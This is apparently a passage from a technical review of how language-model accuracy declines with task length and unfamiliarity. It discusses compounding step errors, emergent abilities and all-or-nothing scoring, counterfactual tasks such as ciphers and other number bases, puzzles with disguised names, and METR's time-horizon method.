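In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used similar reasoning to argue that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, might have inherent limits. They tested models on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to near zero as the problems grew.

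Dziri and colleagues compared each intermediate result in a model's written working with the correct one. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct calculation from wrong inputs. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, and they concluded that the models could carry out single steps but not combine them. But one early slip makes every result that depends on it wrong, so occasional slips would produce the same pattern.

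Another of their findings is harder to explain by slips. On multiplication problems of a size not included in a model's task-specific training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error. Those answers apparently came from somewhere other than the working, such as memory.

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. Let s_n be the chance that a result is correct after n repetitions of an operation, ε the chance of an error on a correct input, and c the highest chance of returning from a wrong result to the right one. Then:

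s_n ≤ (1 − ε)s_{n−1} + c(1 − s_{n−1})

As n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, accuracy eventually falls to about 9% or less. The argument assumes that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right answer by luck. That is reasonable for a model that writes its working once, but not for one that checks it. If c were 9% and ε were still 1%, the limit would be 90%. The proof therefore can't show that long solutions must fail, because it assumes that recovery is rare.

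*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that GPT-4's multiplication accuracy also fell too steeply, from 59% with three-digit numbers to 4% with four-digit numbers, to be explained by a constant error rate per step. The schoolbook method multiplies 9 pairs of digits for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers. If the total number of steps grew in the same proportion, a constant error rate would predict about 39% accuracy with four-digit numbers.

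So models may be matching patterns from their training instead of applying a general method, which is the other hypothesis in *Faith and Fate*. After Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on worked solutions, it was nearly perfect on problems like those in its training and failed entirely on more complex ones. All of these models are now obsolete.

Some critics of language models have applied the compounding argument to every token, which would make any long answer almost certain to fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a few tokens are decisive. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 decisive ones with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%. The answer is then correct about 81% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. This distinction between tokens helps less with the Tower of Hanoi, where every move is decisive and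 the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk.

### Scores that count only perfect answers

The same formula can describe many models on one task, with n fixed and p rising as models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that were missing in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring had created many of these jumps. The table illustrates their argument for a five-digit answer.

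| Chance that each digit is right | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The models improve steadily in the last column, but in the middle column the ability seems to appear between the second and third rows. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems. When they rescored the answers by counting the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one, the jumps became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the small models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right.

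More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two measures that mark each answer either right or wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, and they did not claim that all sudden improvements were illusions.

Critics have questioned the alternative scores. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Partial credit also failed to remove the jumps on three tasks in the 2022 paper.

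*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar problem with the Brier score, which compares a model's stated probabilities with the correct answer. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5. One that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better, although neither model uses the question. A smooth improvement in this score may therefore have little to do with the ability being tested.

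A later experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe, suggests that scores can change suddenly in one network but gradually across many. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size, with different random seeds. Near the size where scores jumped, only some networks learned the task, and the share that did rose smoothly with size.

When a benchmark varies difficulty, the debate supports recording more than whether each answer was perfect. Counting all the correct moves is awkward in the Tower of Hanoi, because later moves may be illegal after one wrong move. The number of correct moves before the first error is a more useful measure.

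### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail on long tasks even when they have nothing to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model therefore did not have to plan which numbers to add or know their values beforehand.

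All but the smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant per-step accuracy of 99% would get through 69 turns without a mistake about half the time. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when each was a separate task, so the main difficulty was keeping the total up to date while doing both.

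Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer, which can lower scores by itself, or because the models were imitating their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

When every earlier answer in the conversation was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect on turn 100, while smaller ones had declined. Adding errors to the history lowered the accuracy of both large and small models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting older turns from the conversation also helped models that didn't reason first.

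Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first error, because no error came before it. If one mistake fails the whole item, later mistakes don't affect the score. The effect matters more when a model can still recover, for instance while working on an answer or when an agent (a model that acts through tools) can undo a wrong action. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they note that such judgements are subjective.

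In another test, the models received all the words at once and could reason before giving the total. The table shows the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy, and the constant per-step accuracy that would give 80% at that length.

| Model | Longest list | Equivalent per-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
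| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list was five times as long as Claude's, although their equivalent per-step accuracies differed by only about 0.04 percentage points. Both models date from 2025 and now have successors. The large models that answered without reasoning could not add more than about six numbers at once.

A network could in theory add many numbers at once instead of one by one. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of small matrix multiplications, which are probably harder to shortcut this way, and found a similar benefit from reasoning. They consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks offer many more possible actions.

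### Testing for a constant error rate

If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, then ln(accuracy) = n × ln(p) for a task of n steps, so log accuracy plotted against the number of steps is a straight line. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with three repetitive tasks. The simplest was replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, and the others were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The five models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none could run code.

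All 19 curves, each for one model on one version of a task, bent downwards from the straight line by far more than chance would explain. The models were nearly perfect on short problems, then their accuracy fell sharply around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 symbols. These lengths are far below the models' input limits, so those limits did not cause the fall.

This is strong evidence against a constant error rate on these tasks, but it doesn't show why errors became more common. Four curves that allow a sharper fall fitted the results about equally well, and Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Prompts usually contained ten problems, so longer problems also meant much longer replies. A model that put less effort into long replies could have produced the same bend. The comparison also can't distinguish models getting worse as they worked through a string from models being less accurate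 from the start on longer strings.

Results from agents are mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. These averages include steps taken after an agent had made an error, and later steps may also have been harder, so the drop is only weak evidence that a first error becomes more likely as a run goes on.

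*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short ones. If its error rate stayed constant, it would complete 0.758^4, or 33.0%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist with a mistake instead of recovering. Other models didn't show the same decline. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks, and the average for all ten models was about the same on long tasks (50.5%) as on very long ones (52.1%).

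### Uniform errors and hard steps

Meyerson and colleagues provide a more direct measurement. They estimated the error rate on single moves for the system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, and it stayed about the same as they added disks. Individual moves are therefore not much harder in a large puzzle than in a small one, at least when the model receives the current position and a strategy. Because they supplied the strategy, the experiment tested execution and not the ability to find a strategy, which they call insight.

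The system used GPT-4.1-mini and required a lead of three votes for each move. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case for voting, a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). When p is 99.9%, the chance of making 1,048,575 correct moves in a row is less than 1 in 10^455 without voting and about 99.9% with a lead of three votes.

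Voting fails if the most common answer to a step is wrong. The vote on one of the million moves took 18 rounds, for no obvious reason, but the right answer still won. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found much worse steps in checker jumping, one of the puzzles in Apple's study. They supplied the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, along with the new position after each move.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time. In checker jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The moves that a model often got wrong were mostly different from one model to another, which suggests that they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

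The success rates show the effect of these steps. With 11 checkers of each colour, the solution takes 143 moves, and o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with it. With 12 of each colour, the solution takes 168 moves. If errors were spread evenly, the rates would have fallen to about 10% and 72%, but they fell to 0% and 16%.

Most errors at the hardest steps came from copying the board. When a move extended a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, might help, but they did not test this. If they are right, the notation caused much of the collapse, since larger puzzles produce longer rows of identical letters.

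When votes on the next move disagree, their own method asks the model for several moves ahead, then combines predictions that started from different positions. With this method, o4-mini solved 56% of the puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour and 76% of those with 13. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when a request began at that move, and every time when the request began two moves earlier. Its failures on that move were therefore not evidence of a general inability to make it.

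### Where the first error falls

The position of the first error can help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can calculate the hazard at each step, which is the share of still-correct attempts that fail there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the chance of completing n steps without an error as (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ), where λₜ is the hazard at step t. If every λₜ is 1 − p, this becomes p^n.

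A count of first errors can be misleading because it falls as attempts go on even when the error rate is constant. If 1,000 attempts each have a 1% chance of error at every move, about 395 make their first error in the first 50 moves, 239 in the next 50 and 145 in the 50 after that. The counts fall only because fewer error-free attempts remain. Early first errors, like those around move 40 of 255 in Apple's experiment, are therefore compatible with a constant error rate and don't by themselves indicate a failure to plan.

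| Explanation | Log accuracy plotted against steps | First errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | Straight line | The hazard is the same at every step and puzzle size | Voting on each step |
| Error rate that rises during the task | Line bends downwards | The hazard grows with the step number | Restarting from the current position without the earlier text |
| A few hard steps | Sudden drops when a puzzle includes a hard step | Repeated attempts fail at the same places | Different notation or a different starting point, but not more votes |
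| Failure to plan | Depends on which puzzles need a plan, not on length alone | Errors begin at choices that require looking ahead | Supplying the plan |

To apply the last row, researchers have to count legal moves that make no progress as errors. A model without a plan can move disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule, so a program that records only illegal moves would not detect this failure.

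A plot of log accuracy against the number of moves can also be straight when the error rate isn't constant. Suppose half of a model's attempts have a per-step accuracy of 99.9% and half have 98%, perhaps because the model sometimes chooses a worse method. Overall, the model succeeds 75% of the time over 31 moves and 39% over 255 moves. A constant error rate that gave 75% at 31 moves would give only about 10% at 255. Differences between attempts therefore bend the line upwards, which can cancel out the downward bend from an error rate that rises during each attempt.

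Small repeated errors may explain the Tower of Hanoi results that Igbinedion and colleagues collected. o4-mini solved 61% of eight-disk puzzles. At a constant error rate per move, it would have solved about 14% of ten-disk puzzles, but it solved 22%. The other five models also did better with ten disks than this calculation predicts. The accuracy figures are too rough to establish the cause, but they don't show the steeper fall that a sudden loss of ability would produce.

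### Is reliable execution part of the capability?

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. Their experiment supports this for tasks where the model already has the plan, because it doesn't have to reason about what to do next. For the Tower of Hanoi, a falling accuracy curve that fits p^n is evidence about how often the model makes execution errors. Testing planning would require other evidence, such as the model's choices in unfamiliar positions.

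Execution and planning are not always separable. To find a plan, a model may have to imagine hundreds of positions and remember which ones it has ruled out. Any of these steps can go wrong, so a model that often makes mistakes may be unable to find a long plan even if it understands the rules and knows how to search. Its failure would then be a real limit on its planning under those conditions, even though unreliable execution caused it.

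Reliable execution also matters whether or not mistakes in it count as failures of reasoning. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete a 500-step procedure without error only about 61% of the time. That would be a serious limitation for a company using the model if a single mistake could ruin the result. The same model might be good enough if the company could check each step and repeat the wrong ones.

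## Are harder items also less familiar to the model?

A model's error rate per step may depend on how often similar steps appeared in its training text. If larger items are rarer in that text, the model may make more mistakes per step on them, even when the steps are no harder.

Harder items can be less familiar to a model even when every item is freshly generated. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, so a model could have met almost all of them in training. Four-digit numbers allow 81 million such sums, most of which have probably never appeared in any text. Moving from two digits to four therefore makes the sums rarer as well as longer. The same may be true of puzzles. Apple's researchers suggested that examples of larger river-crossing puzzles were scarce in training data. A new item can also have a common format or a predictable answer.

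To separate familiarity from difficulty, researchers keep the procedure the same and change how common it is.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same procedure decodes a shift of 2 and a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common online because internet forums often use it to hide spoilers.

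McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded text much better when its letters were shifted by 13 than when they were shifted by 2. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

The probability of the answer also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% of jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The substituted words matched the originals in length, so longer words can't explain the difference.

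Bayes' rule shows why a model trained to predict text might behave this way:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is how likely the answer is as ordinary text. It should make no difference here, because only one answer fits the coded text. But a model that decodes imperfectly will give some weight to several answers. Suppose that, judging by the letters alone, the correct sentence is 20 times as likely as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as likely in ordinary text. The model will then favour the wrong one by 5 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation.

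These results are now dated. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and found much higher scores but a similar spread. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared in o1-preview. For example, the model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. But the gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order.

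A gap between scores on common and rare versions can appear only on hard items even if those items are no rarer than the easy ones. Suppose rarity always lowers the log odds of success by 1. If a model succeeds 99% of the time on the common version of an easy item, it succeeds 97% of the time on the rare version, and the 2-point gap is easy to miss. If it succeeds 50% of the time on the common version of a harder item, it succeeds 27% of the time on the rare version, a gap of 23 points.

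### Arithmetic in other bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In one task, models had to add numbers in an unusual base. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine, so 25 + 36 is 62 rather than 61 as in base 10.

A model asked to add in base 9 might ignore the instruction and add in base 10. To test for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the whole number that comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 10 comes after 8. GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time in base 9 but got 38.6% of two-digit sums right. Misunderstanding the base can't easily explain a gap that large.

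The table shows the percentage of sums that GPT-4 got right when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Base | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| 8 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 14.6 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 33.2 | 9.1 |

On two-digit sums, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. This suggests that a base's frequency mattered more than its closeness to base 10.

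Wu and colleagues also noticed that accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 as the numbers grew. They attributed this to memorised answers, since recall would hardly depend on the length of the sum. But GPT-4 can't have memorised most of the 81 million four-digit sums, so its 83.4% accuracy must come largely from a procedure, though perhaps one it learned mainly in base 10. Whether accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 also depends on how the fall is measured. From two digits to four, the log odds of success fell by 2.4 in base 10, more than the 1.3 in base 9 but less than the 3.3 in base 16.

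The bases may also differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. These differences seem too small to explain a 60-point gap.

Worked examples closed most of the gap. GPT-4 got 88.4% of two-digit sums right in base 9 with 16 examples in the prompt, and a single example raised its base 8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained in base 9, but the improvement is at least as informative, because a model that can learn to add in base 9 from 16 examples already has most of what the task requires.

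### Blocksworld with disguised names

Researchers have tested newer models in a similar way on planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, one of the puzzles in Apple's study, the four actions are picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking a block. Researchers describe the rules in a formal language, so they can rename every action and object without changing the puzzle. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of replacement names. One set calls the four actions attack, succumb, overcome and feast, and another uses meaningless strings such as "tltezi". Random strings remove the clues in the original names, and ordinary words can also mislead a model about what an action does.

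Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used random strings in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight planning domains, and gave the models no tools. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks.

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
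| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 tasks whether or not the names were meaningful, because it doesn't use their meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched that total when the names were meaningless. In Blocksworld alone, replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones reduced DeepSeek-R1's total from 19 tasks to 3 and GPT-5's from 21 to 12, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 34 to 31.

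Gemini 3.1 Pro could still have benefited from familiarity, because its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had kept its scores up, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. Prior exposure to these domains therefore explains little of its success.

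The remaining drop may not be entirely due to unfamiliarity either. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit, so it may have run out of tokens before finishing a few of them.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the older model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names replaced. The model solved 27 puzzles with the original names and 16 with all the names replaced, and it never refused.

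Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the names, since the shortest solutions stayed the same. But the failures included badly written actions as well as illegal ones, and the scoring program rejected any name that didn't match the disguise. Some failures may therefore have been errors in copying meaningless strings, an auxiliary demand that the disguise adds.

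### The exchange over letter strings

The same objection is central to the dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues concluded in 2023 that they can, based on GPT-3's scores on letter-string problems. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m.

Critics suspected that models did well partly because the problems used the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), shuffled the alphabet and used larger gaps between letters, and GPT-3's performance declined. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced it with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% over all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-4 averaged 45.2%, and its accuracy dropped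 sharply when the alphabet changed.

On the hardest problems, changing the alphabet made little difference to scores. People averaged 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, so neither score could drop much. A test for a familiarity effect that used only these problems would probably have missed it.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's work. To test their explanation that problems with a shuffled alphabet also require counting, they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. It solved 70 of 120 problems, a rate statistically indistinguishable from people's, whereas GPT-4 without code did much worse. A second shuffled alphabet gave almost the same result, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had seen the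 problems in training.

One group of problems fits the counting explanation especially well. GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, and it got nine out of ten wrong. The one it got right was the only one where it used code to find the size of the gap.

But Webb and colleagues also told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length. Written reasoning alone might have produced some of the improvement. Letting GPT-4 reason without code would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of code.

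Lewis and Mitchell also have some evidence against the counting explanation. When they asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, the models were generally accurate. Trouble finding a single neighbouring letter therefore can't be the whole explanation, although an analogy may require several such steps.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on grids of digits, where counting letters is irrelevant. The missing entry is normally at the bottom right. When they moved it to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the changed ones. GPT-4 could say where the missing entry was in all nine positions tested. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy.

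When the gap is at the end, a model can continue the text, as it did throughout training, so an unfamiliar format is a plausible cause. GPT-4's success with code is evidence that it could solve many analogies in a strange alphabet, but the grid results suggest that its ability still depended on how researchers presented the problem. Neither side tested models trained to reason at length, so the exchange doesn't settle what current models can do.

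### Training on generated puzzles

Developers can also make a test familiar on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that a program marks as correct. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty for training and testing models. *RLVE* (2025) describes similar generators, including one that produces longer lists to sort at higher difficulty levels.

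Suppose a developer trains a model to sort lists of up to 50 numbers, and its accuracy drops on lists of 60. The drop could occur because the model wasn't trained on lists that long or because its ability to sort is more generally limited. An outside tester who doesn't know the maximum list length in training would have trouble telling which.

Researchers who train a model themselves can choose the hardest level it trains on. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on easy mathematics problems and logic puzzles, then tested it on larger problems of the same kind. Its accuracy on logic grid puzzles started at 30%. Training raised it by 61 points on new puzzles at the trained levels and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 points on harder problems.

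When the task was to find the greatest common factor of two numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 was 3% both before and after training on levels 1 to 4. If the model had failed at level 5 mainly because the problems were unfamiliar, training on such similar problems should have helped a little. This suggests that something else limited accuracy, although 1,000 training problems may have been too few.

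*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) gives more detail for Rubik's Cube. It reports the following success rates for a small Qwen model trained on cubes scrambled with a few turns and tested on cubes scrambled with more.

| Turns in training | Tested on 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | – | 43% | 35% | 19% |
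| 3 | – | – | 58% | 45% |

In each row, accuracy falls as the cubes get harder, as in an ordinary success curve. The columns show how much the curve depends on training. For five-turn cubes, success on the same test rose from 12% to 45% as the training puzzles became more similar to it. The rise doesn't show whether the model had become more familiar with such cubes or had learned a better method for solving them.

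A model's design, as well as its training examples, affects how well it solves harder items. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. The training included Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes, which the player pushes onto targets, and a puzzle about connecting coloured dots on boards of up to 8 × 8 squares. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles, but models that generated one frame at a time solved 32% to 51%. The larger puzzles were outside the training range for both types, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why one type failed.

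Gains from training carried over less often to problems that combined skills in new ways. Sun and colleagues trained models on two skills separately, such as finding the common factors of whole numbers and solving polynomial equations, then gave them problems that required both, such as finding the common factors of two polynomials. Although the models improved at each skill, they didn't reliably improve at the combined problems. But a combined problem can be harder even for a model that has no trouble combining skills. If a model applied each skill correctly 70% of the time, independently, it would get both right only 49% of the time, so a failure to combine them would show up as a score below 49%.

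When a problem looked familiar but required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. On one type of matrix problem, training lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model had become more likely to use the method it had practised.

A wholly different type of problem is a stricter test of transfer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model trained only on logic puzzles and tested on olympiad mathematics. The paper concentrates on the hardest mathematics set because the model soon solves most problems in the easier sets when given several attempts, which leaves little room for improvement. It measures both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. If only single-attempt accuracy rose, training would have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

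### Which patterns point to familiarity?

A designer can check whether familiarity explains a falling curve by testing common and rare versions of the items at every difficulty level. The table gives the most likely interpretation of several results, assuming that the rare version requires no extra work.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The rare version scores lower at the same size | Familiarity affects the score |
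| Both versions fall by similar amounts in log odds as size increases | The added size lowers the score, and the rarity of the version doesn't change its effect much |
| The rare version falls much faster in log odds | The model's method depends on familiar material |
| Only the common version exists, and it falls | Familiarity and the intended demand both fit |
| Scores fall just beyond the sizes used in training | Both fit, unless further training fails to move the drop |
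| A few worked examples restore the rare version's score | The model had most of the ability but didn't apply it unprompted |

Similar slopes don't completely rule out familiarity. Disguising a puzzle removes the help that names give, but an eight-disk puzzle may still be rarer than a three-disk one, whatever names it uses. In that case, both versions would become less familiar at the same rate as the puzzles get larger.

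### Does dependence on familiarity count against a capability?

People depend on familiarity too, and most would add more slowly in base 9 than in base 10. Wu and colleagues expect that people could still add correctly in base 9 given enough time, and compare this to the distinction between competence and performance. They didn't test people, so the comparison with GPT-4 is a hypothesis. They also describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, because models that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the altered ones.

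Whether failures on unfamiliar items count against a model depends on how broad a capability the researcher claims. GPT-4's failures in base 9 count against the claim that it had a general method of addition it could apply in any base without help, but not against the claim that it could add in base 10. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for models, and deliberately avoid saying that models can't do them.

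The size of the drop also matters. GPT-4.1 solved no planning tasks once the names were removed, so its few earlier successes are poor evidence of a general ability to plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 94% as many tasks as before, which would be hard to explain if it relied mainly on familiar names. It used the names when it had them, as a person would, but could usually plan without them.

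## Is difficulty for people or algorithms also difficulty for the model?

Disguising the names in a planning puzzle makes it harder for many language models but not for a conventional planning program. A designer who measured difficulty by how much computation the program needed would rate the two versions as equally hard. Designers of many difficulty axes risk the same error, because they rate items by how long people take, how hard people think the items are, or how much searching an algorithm would do, and assume that the same items will be hard for the model.

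A task's difficulty for people can overstate or understate its difficulty for a model. Epoch AI's *Where Is My Ten Minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People scored about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

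| Measure of difficulty | How researchers obtain it | Why it may not match difficulty for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Time people on the task, or ask experts to estimate | Typing and reading take people a long time but may be easy for a model |
| Human ratings | Ask people how hard an item is, or use exam levels or prices | Raters usually have people in mind |
| Computational measures | Count possible arrangements, solution steps or a solver's dead ends | The model may not work like the algorithm |
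| Models' own results | Estimate difficulty from many models' right and wrong answers | It matches the models tested, but perhaps not newer ones, and doesn't explain the difficulty |

Difficulty estimated from models' own results is the most direct measure, but few readers could interpret an item difficulty of 1.3. How long a task takes humans is an attractive scale because most people have a rough idea of what a four-hour task is like. The best-known use of this scale is the time horizon developed by METR, a research non-profit.

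### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time people take. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

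In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. They take people anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours.

To find a task's human time, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. It typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's value. Long tasks depend on such values much more, since METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer.

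METR then fits the logistic curve from item response theory to each model's results, with the logarithm of human time in place of an item's difficulty:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the slope. When P is one half, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

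The average slope on METR's original tasks was about 0.6, which means doubling the time a task takes humans multiplies the model's odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 24 minutes.

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

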